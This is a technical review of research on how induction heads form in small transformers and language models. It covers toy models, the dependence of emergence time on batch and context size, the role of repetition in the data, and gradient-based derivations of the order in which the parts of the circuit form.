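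The two solutions, memorising and using context, compete. The network comes to rely more on context when there are more classes to memorise or when the target's class appears several times in each sequence. Reddy proposes that the two kinds of learning proceed independently at different speeds until one has removed the loss, leaving little for the other to learn from. A follow-up, *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (2024), is also about these differences in speed. However, the network learns to do both when the training data contain some sequences that require memorisation and others that require context.

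### From a slow phase to an abrupt one

Reddy tracked four measures during training in a setting that strongly favours using context, and aligned six runs at the point where accuracy on new classes passed 50%.

| Measure | When it rises |
|---|---|
| Probability of predicting some label that is in the context | Slow phase before the transition |
| The target's total attention to labels, layer 2 | Slow phase before the transition |
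| Attention from each token to the one before it, layer 1 | At the transition |
| The target's attention to the correct label, layer 2 | At the transition |

In the slow phase, the network learns to pick one of the eight labels in the context at random, which raises accuracy from 1 in 32 to 1 in 8. The previous-token pattern and the induction pattern then appear together, so these curves don't show which comes first.

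To find out what the transition depends on, Reddy replaced both attention layers with formulas containing three adjustable numbers. These set how strongly a token attends to its predecessor, how strongly the target attends to labels whose predecessor matches it, and how strongly the target attends to labels in general. The small model went through the same abrupt transition. It still did so when Reddy fixed the third number at zero, so the transition does not require the target to attend to labels in general. With only the other two numbers and the trained classifier, the model reproduced all the effects of the data that Reddy had found in the full network.

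He then reduced the problem further, to a formula for the loss:

$$y=\alpha\,\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta}+N},\qquad z=\frac{e^{y}-1}{e^{y}+2N}\,\xi,\qquad z'=\frac{e^{y}}{e^{y}+2N}\,\xi$$

$$\mathcal{L}=\log\!\left(1+(N-1)\,e^{-z}+(L-N)\,e^{-z'}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of labels in the context and $L$ is the total number of labels. The strength of attention to the previous token is $\beta$, the strength of matching is $\alpha$, and $\xi$ describes how well the classifier tells labels apart. The correct label leads the other labels in the context by $z$ and labels absent from the context by $z'$.

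If all three parameters start at zero, only $\xi$ has a nonzero slope, equal to $(L-N)/(L(2N+1))$, or 0.044 for 32 labels and 8 in the context. The slope for $\alpha$ is proportional to $\xi$, and the slope for $\beta$ is proportional to both $\xi$ and $\alpha$. The classifier therefore has to improve before matching can begin, and matching has to begin before attending to the previous token helps. Matching can begin without a proper previous-token head because a first layer that spreads its attention evenly still gives about a ninth of it to the previous token. In Reddy's simulation, $\xi$ rises gradually, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ then grow quickly.

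The formula predicts that training will struggle when the context contains every label, because the initial slope is zero when $L=N$. Reddy trained the small model with eight labels, all present in each context. Only two of six runs learned to use the context, and the other four settled on a worse solution. The full network was also unreliable in this setting. So learning to guess among the labels in the context seems to help the induction circuit form, although the guessing requires no composition.

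Language models can use a similar partial solution, simply copying tokens from the text, because a text contains only a small part of the vocabulary. Reddy warns that larger models may use different mechanisms, and that weight tying, which uses the same matrix to embed and predict tokens, might make the slow phase unnecessary.

### A simpler solution that gets in the way

In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) found that a simpler solution had the opposite effect. They generated each training sequence from its own Markov chain, a random process in which the probabilities of the next token depend only on the current one. Most of their chains have two or three possible tokens, and each sequence is 100 tokens long. The transition probabilities differ between sequences, so a model must estimate them from the context.

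The best estimate counts what followed the current token earlier. If token $i$ has occurred with a successor $N_i$ times, and that successor was $j$ in $c_{ij}$ cases, the probability of $j$ with $k$ possible tokens is

$$\frac{c_{ij}+1}{N_i+k} .$$

For the sequence 1 2 1 2 1 2 1, token 2 has followed token 1 all three times, so its probability is 4/5. A model that only counted how often each token occurs would estimate about 3/7. An induction head can make the better estimate by spreading its attention evenly over the tokens that followed a 1. Edelman and colleagues call such a head a statistical induction head.

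The transformer had two attention-only layers and a residual stream with 16 dimensions. It first predicted all tokens with equal probability, then relied on counts of single tokens for a long time. The loss dropped abruptly when the model began to use pairs of tokens. By the end of training, the attention patterns of the two layers were those of an induction circuit. Ten runs with different seeds went through the same phases at somewhat different times. One-layer models never got past counting single tokens, even with eight times as much training.

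When Edelman and colleagues trained the model on sequences in which token counts carry no information, it learned to use pairs much faster and without a long plateau, even when tested on the original kind of sequence. They conclude that the simpler solution, counting single tokens, probably delays the composed one. Their calculations for a simplified model with two attention layers support this. Early in training, counting single tokens pushes the first layer to attend to the current token when it should learn to attend to the previous one.

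However, the change of data also increases the gain from the composed solution. For two possible tokens and long sequences, the calculated gain from using pairs on top of single counts is about 0.08 nats per token on the original data. It is about 0.19 on data in which both tokens are equally frequent in every chain, so that counts are useless. This larger gain would speed up learning even if the simpler solution did no harm.

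The results of Reddy and of Edelman and colleagues may be compatible. In both cases the researchers changed the data so that a partial solution no longer helped, but in Reddy's network induction then became harder to learn. The difference may depend on whether the partial solution trains something the circuit needs. In Reddy's task, guessing among the labels in the context trains the classifier, which the induction head also relies on. In the Markov task, counting tokens trains the first layer to behave in a way that later training must undo, and with only two or three tokens there is little to learn about copying. A language model has many partial solutions available at once, and some may help the circuit form while others delay it.

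### Which layer learns first

In Edelman and colleagues' simplified model, the second layer begins to match identical tokens after a single training step, while the first layer finds the previous token only after the second layer has started. Reddy's formula gives the same order. Edelman and colleagues observed a similar order in their transformers but describe that evidence as less clear.

In Hoogland and colleagues' language model, previous-token scores rose before prefix-matching scores. The studies may disagree partly because they measure different things, as a second layer's weights can favour matching long before its attention pattern changes. The tasks also differ, since a previous-token head in the Markov task is useless until the second layer can match.

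A score that tracks only attention to the preceding token misses part of how the head forms. Shortly before the loss drops, the first layer of Edelman and colleagues' transformers attends more to tokens an odd number of places back, including three or five, than to those an even number back, even though only the token one place back is useful.

Edelman and colleagues also trained models with three heads per layer on sequences in which the next token depends on the previous two. The models went through four phases, first giving every token equal probability, then predicting from the frequencies of single tokens, pairs and triples in turn. Models with one head per layer got no further than pairs. A circuit that matches longer patterns therefore seems to form after the simpler one and to need more heads.

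Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) later proved, in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, that when a modified transformer is trained on a minimal task, its weights stay within a 19-dimensional subspace of weight space. In their experiments, only three of these dimensions account for the appearance of the induction head. This matches the number of parts that Singh and colleagues identified, but a dimension of weight space need not correspond to a part that can be clamped.

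### Tasks with more than one possible circuit

The networks above have two layers, so an induction circuit can take only one form, with the earlier head in the first layer and the later head in the second. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) examines a network with three layers and one head in each, trained on four pairs of tokens followed by a query. This network can form three induction circuits, which the paper treats as competitors. After training, the researchers rebuild the network with only one circuit at a time and count the circuit with the lowest loss as the winner. Language models have far more layers and heads, so most of their possible circuits will lose such a competition. A composition score that rises and then falls could come from a losing circuit.

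The network may also learn a solution other than a standard induction head. Singh and colleagues clamped a head so that it attended only to the wrong label, and the network still learned smoothly by copying both labels and then subtracting the wrong one. When there were only two labels in total, such "anti-induction" heads sometimes formed without clamping.

Whether induction heads form depends on the task. *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* (2025) reports clear induction heads in models trained on copying, but none in models trained on linear regression, where the context contains examples of a numerical relationship. *Beyond Induction Heads* (2025) describes several learning phases when a model must work out from examples which task it is facing, compared with the single phase typical of copying tasks. A toy task in which induction is the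 only way to lower the loss can therefore show how the circuit's parts depend on each other, but not how much a language model will rely on the circuit, because in a language model it competes with other ways of using context.

Researchers can also interfere with circuit formation in language models. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* reports that Wang and Murfet (2026) sped up, delayed or prevented induction in a model with 3 million parameters by giving some training tokens more weight in the loss. Reweighting changes how strongly the loss favors the whole circuit, so it doesn't separate the previous-token head from matching or copying. Clamping does separate them, but Singh and colleagues estimate that it takes about three times as much compute per training step as computing a measure on checkpoints. They expect it could still take less compute overall in a large model, provided that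 the isolated parts learn as quickly there as they did in the small one.

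## How data, context length and batch size shift the moment of formation

In *Predicting the Formation of Induction Heads*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) trained small language models on ordinary web text with different context sizes (the number of tokens in each training sequence) and batch sizes (the number of sequences processed before each weight update). These two settings largely predict when induction heads form, provided the text contains enough repetition for them to form at all.

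The study mainly tracks prefix matching, so it dates when some head starts to attend like an induction head, not when two heads begin to compose. The prefix-matching score can't distinguish K-composition from the positional route, and GPT-2 models can use either.

### How to locate the emergence point

In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama and colleagues mainly used models with two layers of eight heads, each trained on 1 billion tokens. In one series, they kept the batch size at 16 and repeatedly doubled the context size from 4 to 2,048 tokens. In the other, they kept the context size at 1,024 tokens and repeatedly doubled the batch size from 4 to 512. The revised version of the paper also includes models with 12 and 24 layers and six Pythia models.

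At each checkpoint, they recorded the highest prefix-matching score of any head. The curve is flat at first, then rises steeply and levels off. They fitted three connected straight lines to it and took the point where the first two meet as the emergence point. This point marks the start of the rise. Aoyama and Wilcox had dated induction heads by when the score passed a threshold, which happens later.

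The first version of the study saved checkpoints every 10 million tokens between 10 and 100 million, and every 100 million after that, so its late emergence points are less precise than its early ones.

### A formula for the number of updates

Aoyama and colleagues fitted a formula to 35 models. With $B$ for the batch size and $C$ for the context size, the number of updates before induction heads emerge is

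$$U \approx \frac{575{,}500}{B^{0.369}\; C^{0.616}} .$$

For a batch of 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, $16^{0.369}$ is about 2.78 and $1{,}024^{0.616}$ about 71.5, so the formula gives roughly 2,900 updates, or about 47 million tokens at 16,384 tokens per update. The emergence point for this configuration averaged about 3,200 updates across three random seeds. The table compares the formula with all six configurations trained with three seeds.

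| Batch size | Context size | Updates, formula | Updates, observed | Tokens, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 16,000 | 20,300 | 21 million |
| 16 | 256 | 6,800 | 6,700 | 28 million |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,900 | 3,200 | 53 million |
| 16 | 2,048 | 1,900 | 2,900 | 94 million |
| 128 | 1,024 | 1,300 | 970 | 127 million |
| 512 | 1,024 | 800 | 810 | 426 million |

The fit included these configurations, so the table doesn't show how well the formula predicts new ones. To test that, Aoyama and colleagues fitted the formula to four fifths of the models at a time and predicted the emergence points of the rest. The predictions explained between 77% and 93% of the variation in those points on a logarithmic scale.

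The first version of the paper gave the number of updates more simply as a constant divided by $\sqrt{BC}$. Its main text mistakenly shows a multiplication, but the appendix shows the division. The revised exponents differ from one half and from each other, so increasing the context length reduces the number of updates more than increasing the batch size by the same factor does.

Adding model size to the formula made no difference, although the models range from 50 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In the small networks that Singh and colleagues studied, more candidate induction heads made learning faster, but here models with 24 layers did not start forming induction heads sooner than models with two layers.

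The delay between a head attending to the right token and the model predicting that token depends on the training settings. Aoyama and colleagues also fitted a formula to accuracy on an associative recall task. For a batch size of 16 and a context length of 1,024, it gives about 9,200 updates, three times as many as for prefix matching. For a batch size of 512, it gives about 1,200, one and a half times as many as for prefix matching.

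### Fewer updates or fewer tokens

Ranking the six configurations in the table by the number of updates before induction heads formed gives the opposite order from ranking them by tokens. The run with a batch size of 512 needed the fewest updates but the most tokens, while the run with a context length of 64 needed the most updates but the fewest tokens.

The fitted exponents imply that doubling the batch size reduces the number of updates before formation by about 23% but increases the number of tokens by about 55%. Doubling the context length reduces updates by about 35% and increases tokens by about 31%. The token count rises in both cases because each update uses twice as many tokens, while the number of updates falls by less than half.

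Larger batches therefore make induction heads form earlier when training is measured in updates, but not when it is measured in tokens. Updates are the natural unit for studying how training changes the weights step by step, while tokens measure how much text the model needs. In the first version of their paper, Aoyama and colleagues proposed a compromise, the number of updates multiplied by $\sqrt{BC}$. Across the six configurations, the emergence point varies by a factor of 25 in updates and 20 in tokens, but by less than 2 in this unit.

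The fraction of the training run is a less reliable measure of when induction heads form. Xu reports that most of the induction heads present at the end of training appear within about the first 1% of the run, but that percentage depends on how long the developers chose to continue training.

Earlier formation also does not mean a better model. Aoyama and colleagues plotted final validation loss against the emergence point and found a V-shaped curve, with the lowest loss in models that formed induction heads at intermediate times.

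### Applying the formula to other models

The formula can be compared with other runs in which researchers reported when induction heads formed.

| Run | Batch and context | Formula, tokens | Reported, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, dated by Aoyama and Wilcox | 1,024 × 2,048 | 0.9 billion | about 2 billion |
| Small models of Olsson and colleagues | about 120 × 8,192 | 0.4 billion | about 1–3 billion |
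| Two-layer model of Hoogland and colleagues | 100 × 1,024 | 0.15 billion | rise begins after about 0.9 billion |

The formula's date is too early in every case. For Pythia, the difference may come mostly from how formation is defined, since the formula gives the start of the rise. Xu's measurements are consistent with this explanation, because the strongest induction head in Pythia 1B was still weak at 1.1 billion tokens.

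The other two runs differ from the fitted models in more ways. Olsson and colleagues raised the learning rate over the first 1.5 billion tokens, so it was still low at 0.4 billion. Aoyama and colleagues reached their full learning rate after 1% of training, or 10 million tokens. But Hoogland and colleagues kept the learning rate constant, so warm-up can't explain their result. Their model has no MLPs and 3.4 million parameters, far fewer than any model in the fit.

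The constant in the formula is therefore probably specific to one training recipe, and the exponents may be too. Aoyama and colleagues used the same peak learning rate for every batch size, whereas practitioners often raise it for larger batches. The learning rate also declined over the run. With a batch of 512, a billion tokens is only about 1,900 updates, so induction heads formed more than two fifths of the way through, when the rate had already dropped. This may also explain why larger batches ended with weaker induction heads.

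The effect of context size may reverse at large sizes. In some of the revised version's runs, which use contexts of up to 4,096 tokens, induction heads emerged later at the largest sizes. Aoyama and colleagues suggest that a longer context gives each update more tokens and more repetitions, but also makes the right token harder to find. This difficulty could outweigh the benefits once they level off, though they stress that they have not established this cause. Theoretical work on a minimal task also gives a formation time that grows with the square of the context length.

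### Too little repetition

No induction heads formed with contexts of 4, 8 or 16 tokens, even though the highest scores in these models looked substantial. A head with only a few tokens to choose from can score highly by chance. Aoyama and colleagues simulated random attention and found that a head would have to score above 0.72 at a context of 4, 0.35 at 8 and 0.16 at 16 to stand out from chance.

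Short contexts also contain few repeated pairs of tokens. More than 95% of sequences with 16 tokens or fewer contained none. Aoyama and colleagues separated the effect of repetition from that of context length by keeping the batch and context size fixed and selecting sequences from the text to vary the share that contained a repeated pair. When only 30% of the sequences contained one, no induction heads formed. Higher shares led to stronger induction heads but did not change when the scores began to rise.

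More tokens per update therefore shift the start of the rise, while more repetition makes the rise steeper and the final head stronger. A longer context does both.

The frequency of repetition is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the sequence, and its reliability is the share of those repeated tokens that are followed by the same token as before. In the sequence A B C D E F A B E F, the last four tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 4/10. The reliability is 2/4 because the second A is again followed by B and the second E by F, while the second B is followed by E instead of C and the last F has no successor. Aoyama and colleagues describe these measures as a more precise version of burstiness, a property that Chan and colleagues had linked to in-context learning in image classification. Reddy's network likewise relied more on context when the target's class recurred within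 a sequence.

In the web text that Aoyama and colleagues used, both quantities grow with the context size.

| Context size | Frequency | Reliability | Induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6% | 0.02% | none |
| 16 | 5% | 2% | none |
| 32 | 10% | 5% | none or very weak |
| 64 | 17% | 7% | yes |
| 1,024 | 46% | 14% | yes |

### Setting frequency and reliability directly

Aoyama and colleagues controlled both quantities by generating sequences of 64 tokens. They sampled each token according to how often it follows the previous token in the web text, then forced repetitions at chosen rates in the second half of each sequence. They trained 50 models on different combinations.

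A clear boundary separated the combinations of reliability and frequency that produced induction heads from those that did not, and lowering either value far enough prevented them. At a reliability of 10%, no model formed induction heads, however frequent the repeated tokens were. At a frequency of 10%, models formed them at every reliability above 10%. Aoyama and colleagues conclude that reliability matters more, because swapping the two values changed the outcome but not the expected number of repeated pairs.

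The sampling procedure may exaggerate the difference. When it completes a repeated pair, the second token of that pair has also occurred before, which creates another chance to repeat. As printed, the procedure with a frequency setting of 10% and a reliability of 90% would make nearly half of the tokens in the second half repeats. That would be four to five times as many repeated pairs as with the settings swapped (90% frequency and 10% reliability), so part of the apparent effect of reliability may come from more frequent repeats.

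The boundary also does not carry over directly to natural text. At a context of 64, the web text has a reliability of only 7%, but induction heads still formed. Some natural passages repeat names and phrases far more than others, whereas the generator applies the same rates to every token. Aoyama and colleagues leave open whether uniform rates are a reasonable way to imitate language.

Other corpora contain more repetition. In the Pile, with the same tokenizer and context size, reliability is 35%. Aoyama and colleagues did not train models on the Pile to test whether more repetition changes the emergence point.

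A further experiment replaced the statistics of web text with artificial ones, varying whether the next token depends on the current one, whether tokens fall into categories with similar successors, and whether a few tokens are much more common than the rest. With frequency and reliability both at 10%, induction heads did not form in any setting. With both at 90%, they formed in every setting where tokens depend on their predecessors. At a frequency of 10% and a reliability of 30%, they formed only in the setting with categories and a Zipfian distribution, in which a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, as in natural language. The structure of language therefore seems to matter mainly when there is barely enough repetition for induction heads to form.

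In the 90% settings without any underlying dependence between tokens, the models had low prefix-matching scores but still did well at associative recall. Aoyama and colleagues can't explain this and suggest that another mechanism may be involved. If so, prefix matching misses some of the ways a model learns to continue repeated pairs.

### Induction with four tokens of context

In his comment on the paper by Olsson and colleagues, Tom Lieberum reported that a model easily learned induction on a synthetic dataset with a context of only 4 tokens. Aoyama and colleagues found no induction heads at that context length, but they used web text, so the two results need not conflict. Four tokens are just enough for the pattern A B A B, and a synthetic dataset can include that pattern in every sequence. In the web text, fewer than one token in a hundred is a repeat at this length.

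Lieberum attributed the minimum context length to how useful induction is on a given dataset, not to the model. The formula likewise predicts the timing only when the data contain enough repetition. For a batch size of 16 and a context length of 4, it predicts that induction heads emerge after about 88,000 updates, or under 6 million tokens, but none had formed after a billion tokens.

### Which examples matter

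Studies from 2026 select or reweight training data more finely. Reweighting individual tokens in the loss can speed up induction or almost entirely prevent it. *Patterning* (2026) found that giving more weight to tokens that promote induction also led to more induction heads, with higher prefix-matching scores. The paper also measured previous-token heads, so its evidence covers more of the circuit, but attention scores for two heads do not show that one uses the other's output.

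The frequency and reliability of repeated token pairs may not fully capture how repetition in real text affects induction heads. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) estimated which training examples most influence these heads and added more of them to the training data. This had a stronger effect than adding control examples with the same repeated pairs and triples of tokens, matched for domain and entropy (a measure of unpredictability). Largely the same examples ranked highest across random seeds.

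Diversity may play a similar role for more abstract mechanisms. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) trained models with GPT-2 small's settings on 200 to 200,000 examples, using vocabularies of 50 to 10,000 tokens and either 2 or 10 rules. It reports that diverse data drive the emergence of symbol abstraction heads, which represent the role a token plays in a pattern. The researchers reasoned that diversity makes shortcuts tied to particular tokens less useful. Symbol abstraction heads are not induction heads, so the study does not show whether diversity changes when an induction circuit forms.

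## Gradient theory: why the parts form in sequence

Data and training settings affect when an induction circuit forms, but they don't explain how it starts to form. The previous-token head, matching and copying lower the loss only in combination, so improving any one of them alone at the start of training barely lowers it. Several groups have worked out from the gradients how a network learns the circuit despite this, and which part it learns first.

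### Why three dependent parts take so long

In the toy loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-abc)^2$ that accompanied the clamping experiments, the length of the delay depends on how small the numbers are at the start. If all three start at the same small value $\varepsilon$, they stay equal, and each grows at a rate of $x^2(1-x^3)$. While $x$ is small this is about $x^2$, so numbers that start ten times smaller grow a hundred times more slowly at first. The time until they reach 0.5 is

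$$\int_{\varepsilon}^{0.5}\frac{dx}{x^2(1-x^3)}\approx\frac{1}{\varepsilon}-1.9 .$$

With two numbers, the growth rate is about $x$, and the time increases only with $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$. A single number has no plateau because its gradient is largest at the start.

| Starting value $\varepsilon$ | One number | Two numbers | Three numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.7 | 8.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.7 | 4.1 | 98 |
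| 0.001 | 0.7 | 6.4 | 998 |

With three numbers that start at 0.01, the loss is still at 98% of its initial value after 95 of the 98 time units.

This explains a long plateau followed by a sudden drop, but not why the parts would form in a particular order. Multiplying each number by its growth rate gives $abc(1-abc)$ for all three, so the differences $a^2-b^2$ and $b^2-c^2$ never change, and no number has to finish growing before another can start. If all three start at exactly zero, they stay there.

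When all attention scores are zero, the softmax spreads attention evenly, so an untrained head still passes on a weak signal, the average of the tokens it can see. Gradients flow from the loss back through the output matrix to the attention layers, and an output matrix of zeros blocks them completely. If every matrix starts at zero, only the output matrix can begin to learn immediately.

### Learning from the output downwards

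In *Birth of a Transformer*, Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) observed this order in a small transformer and derived it from the gradients. They generated sequences of 256 characters using the frequencies of character pairs in Shakespeare's text. A few characters act as triggers. Within a sequence, the same output character always follows a given trigger, but the researchers chose that output at random for each sequence. A model can store the ordinary pair frequencies in its weights, but it has to use the context to predict what follows a trigger.

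An ordinary two-layer transformer with one head per layer learned to predict the output characters from a trigger's second appearance onwards. Its accuracy was over 99% when the triggers were the same in all sequences and 95% when they varied. A one-layer model reached about 55%.

To see which weights learn first, Bietti and colleagues simplified the model by freezing the embeddings and value matrices at random values, replacing the query matrices with the identity, and training only four matrices. Random vectors in many dimensions are almost perpendicular to each other, so a matrix can store pairs of vectors $(u, v)$ as a sum of products $v u^{\top}$. Multiplying the matrix by one of the $u$ then returns the paired $v$ with a little noise.

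| Trained matrix | Pairs it has to store |
|---|---|
| First-layer key matrix | Each position with the position before it |
| Second-layer key matrix | Each trigger with the first layer's copy of that trigger |
| Second-layer output matrix | Each attended token with the logit of the same token |
| Feed-forward matrix | Each token with the tokens that usually follow it |

They measured how far each attention and output matrix had got by the share of pairs for which it ranked the correct partner first.

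In one set of experiments, the feed-forward matrix was removed, the loss was counted only on output characters, and some matrices were frozen for the first 300 training steps. While the output matrix was frozen, neither key matrix learned anything. The output matrix learned its pairs even when both key matrices were frozen and attention was close to uniform, although the model's predictions stayed poor. The second-layer key matrix learned more easily with the first layer frozen than the first-layer key matrix did with the second layer frozen. Training everything together worked better than training in stages, possibly because the layers improve each other.

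When Bietti and colleagues trained the full model, it learned the ordinary character pairs first and the induction circuit later. The output matrix again improved early without helping predictions much. Learning was slower when triggers were few or rare, and they suspect this is because the output matrix then takes longer to learn. Learning was also slower when the triggers varied between sequences. They link this to the key matrices, since the second layer then has more possible triggers to store.

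### The argument in three gradient steps

For the derivation, Bietti and colleagues use a single trigger, make all characters equally likely, and count the loss only at the trigger's second appearance. They start the circuit's three matrices at zero and take one gradient step on each in turn. Below, $T$ is the sequence length and $N$ is the vocabulary size.

The output matrix forms first. With uniform attention, the second head receives the average of all the tokens in the sequence. Sequences whose correct answer is some character $k$ differ from other sequences only in that $k$ is certain to appear right after the first trigger. Their average input therefore contains slightly more of $k$, so the gradient links $k$ in the input to $k$ in the output. The strength of this link is proportional to $1/(NT)$, and the wrong links are about $N$ times weaker. The predictions are still close to random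 because the head copies every token in the context equally.

The second-layer key matrix forms next. Since the output matrix now copies whatever the head attends to, attending more to the first output character would lower the loss. The model can pick out that position because the first layer, although untrained, gives each position an average of the tokens up to that point. Suppose that $T$ is 100, the trigger is at positions 49 and 100, and the output character is at position 50. The trigger makes up 2% of the first layer's average at position 50, but only 0.7% on average across all positions. The gradient therefore strengthens the match between the trigger in the query and the trigger in the key.

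The first-layer key matrix forms last. The induction head now attends to keys that contain the trigger, but every key after the trigger's first appearance contains it, so the head's attention is spread over many positions. Moving the first layer's attention at position $t$ towards position $s$ would help if $s$ holds the trigger and $t$ holds the output character. In this data the output character always directly follows the trigger, so the gradient favors attention to the previous token, $s=t-1$. The gradient for position $t$ also contains a factor $1/t$, so early positions learn faster. In the experiments, too, the first layer learned to attend to the previous token much sooner at the first 64 positions than at later ones.

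This derivation shows that learning in this order is possible, but Bietti and colleagues chose the order of the steps themselves. The evidence that a network follows the same order when it isn't imposed comes from the freezing experiments and from joint training. The useful signal in the second step is of order $1/T$, where $T$ is the sequence length, and their bound on the error is of order $T/N$, where $N$ is the vocabulary size. The bound therefore guarantees a clear signal only when the vocabulary is much larger than $T^2$, whereas the experiments used 65 characters and sequences of 256. Bietti and colleagues say that a finer analysis could tighten the bound considerably, and the experiments suggest that the order holds well outside the range the bound covers.

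### From thousands of weights to nineteen numbers

Muşat and colleagues let all the weights train at once, so the order in which the parts form follows from the equations. Each sequence contains $N$ item-label pairs followed by one of the items as a query, and the model must output that item's label. They first trained an ordinary two-layer attention-only transformer with one head per layer on a version of this task. In the trained weights, the first layer attended to the previous position, the second matched the query to what the first layer had retrieved, and the output layer copied the attended label.

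They then built a simplified model that could do the same. In this disentangled model, each layer appends its output to the residual stream instead of adding it, so different kinds of information never overlap. A single matrix replaces the query and key matrices, and there are no value matrices. Each item has a random position vector, and its label has the same vector with the two halves swapped, which lets the first layer learn which label belongs to which item.

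The proof that training has only 19 degrees of freedom relies on symmetry. If the data are isotropic, meaning that no direction is special, rotating all item and label vectors by the same orthogonal matrix $E$ leaves the data distribution and the expected gradient unchanged. But the rotation also turns a block $G$ of the gradient into $E^{\top} G E$, so $G = E^{\top} G E$ for every orthogonal $E$. Only multiples of the identity matrix satisfy this.

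Blocks that compare positions must respect the swap of the two halves, so each is a multiple of the identity plus a multiple of the swap. Blocks that would mix tokens with positions must be zero. Weights that start at zero have this structure, and every gradient step preserves it. This structure leaves 3 free parameters in the first layer, 12 in the second and 4 in the output layer. A model with 32-dimensional vectors has 28,672 weights, but training moves them along only 19 directions.

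Three of the numbers grow large during training. Of these, $\alpha$ sets how strongly a label attends to the item before it, $\beta$ sets how strongly the query attends to labels for which the first layer has retrieved that same item, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly the model outputs what the second layer attends to. (Reddy's formula has the same three parts but uses $\alpha$ for matching and $\beta$ for previous-token attention.) When Muşat and colleagues held the other 16 numbers at zero, the induction head formed in much the same way and slightly sooner.

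### Why the output comes first and the previous-token head last

For the proof of the order, Muşat and colleagues train only these three numbers and always ask for the label of the last item. Let $p$ be the share of its attention that the last label pays to its item, and $q$ the share that the query pays to the correct label. Their equations are equivalent to

$$p=\frac{e^{\alpha}}{e^{\alpha}+2N-2},\qquad q=\frac{e^{\beta p}}{e^{\beta p}+2N-1}$$

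$$\mathcal{L}=1-2\gamma q+\gamma^2\left(q^2+\frac{(1-q)^2}{2N-1}\right)$$

At the start, all three numbers are zero, and $p$ and $q$ are both about $1/(2N)$. Only $\gamma$ has a nonzero slope, equal to $1/N$, because the average of the context contains a little of the correct label. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the model outputs this average, which lowers the loss by only $1/(2N)$, or 3% for 16 pairs. The loss curve therefore barely changes as the output part forms.

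Once $\gamma$ is in place, $\beta$ can grow. Raising the attention score of the correct label now lowers the loss at a rate of about $1/N$. But $\beta$ raises this score only in proportion to $p$, which is about $1/(2N)$, so increasing $\beta$ lowers the loss at a rate of about $1/(2N^2)$.

The slope of $\alpha$ equals the slope of $\beta$ times $\beta(1-p)$. Better previous-token attention therefore doesn't help until matching has begun, and it helps more as matching improves.

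Muşat and colleagues count each number as having emerged when it first reaches ½. They prove that $\gamma$ always emerges before $\beta$, and $\beta$ before $\alpha$. The last column of the table is an approximation from their equations for long contexts.

| Number | Part of the circuit | Proved growth of emergence time | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\gamma$ | Output | proportional to $N$ | $0.7N$ |
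| $\beta$ | Matching | proportional to $N^2$ | $N^2$ |
| $\alpha$ | Previous-token attention | proportional to $N^2$ | $1.7N^2$ |

Doubling the number of pairs thus doubles the time for the output part and quadruples the total. They checked this by training the three-number model with different numbers of pairs and found the predicted order and quadratic growth. These runs used a threshold of 0.1 for $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to make the gap between them easier to see.

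The quadratic rule does not carry over directly to web text, where longer contexts mostly reduced the number of updates before induction heads emerged. Each additional pair in this task adds two more places where the query can wrongly attend, without adding the repetition and predictions that a longer text provides. Muşat and colleagues suggest that burstiness, the tendency of related items to occur close together, may work by shortening the distance a model has to search.

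### Why the first layer settles on the previous token

Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, ask a more general question about the first layer. In their task, a fixed graph assigns each position at most one parent, an earlier position whose token influences its own. Each sequence has its own random table of the probabilities of each token given its parent's token. The last token is random, and the model has to predict the token that would follow it according to the table.

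If every position's parent is the position just before it, the sequence is a Markov chain and an induction head solves the task. If every second position has the preceding one as its parent, the sequence consists of item-label pairs. The model has to learn the graph from the data alone.

Nichani and colleagues prove that gradient descent on a simplified two-layer model finds the graph when every position has at most one parent. The gradient for attention from one position to another depends on the mutual information between their tokens, which measures how much one token reveals about the other. Information can only be lost along a chain, so a token's parent reveals at least as much about it as any more distant ancestor does.

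For example, in a chain of two equally frequent symbols where each token repeats the previous one with probability 0.9, the $\chi^2$ mutual information that Nichani and colleagues use is 0.64 between neighbours, 0.41 at distance two and 0.26 at distance three. The gradient therefore increases attention to the previous token most. In this account, previous-token attention comes from the data, since a different graph would have produced a different pattern.

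In experiments with several graphs, the first layer's attention matrix converged to the graph each time. When positions had several parents, each head in a multi-head model learned part of the graph.

### Proofs that choose the order

Some proofs analyze training that starts with the first layer. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two-stage training converges for Markov chains. In the first stage, the first layer learns to attend to the previous token. In the second, the model's attention sharpens until nearly all of it falls on the desired token. The analysis resembles that of Nichani and colleagues, who also train in stages, according to Muşat and colleagues.

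This doesn't contradict the order that Muşat and colleagues derive, because a training schedule can impose any order that works. But in their equations, $\alpha$ has no gradient while $\beta$ is zero, so an analysis of this circuit that trains the first layer first would need a second layer that can already match tokens to some extent.

*Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* (2026) reports that when attention and the output layer train together, the output weights begin to favor the right answer before the attention weights do. The model did not learn the task correctly when attention was updated once and the output layer was then trained until the loss converged.

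### Which assumptions matter most

All of these derivations simplify training in similar ways, though not every one makes every assumption.

| Assumption | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| Trained weights start at zero | Heads that happen to start with useful overlaps |
| Each gradient averages over all possible data | Noise from small batches |
| Isotropic data | Tokens that resemble each other or occur more often |
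| Merged query and key matrices, frozen or missing value matrices | The need to learn several matrices whose product matters |
| Loss on the final prediction only | Other uses for information about the preceding token |

The order in which the parts form seems to depend least on the assumptions about noise and isotropy. Reducing training to 19 numbers requires isotropy, but Bietti and colleagues found the same order when training with ordinary batches on characters with unequal frequencies.

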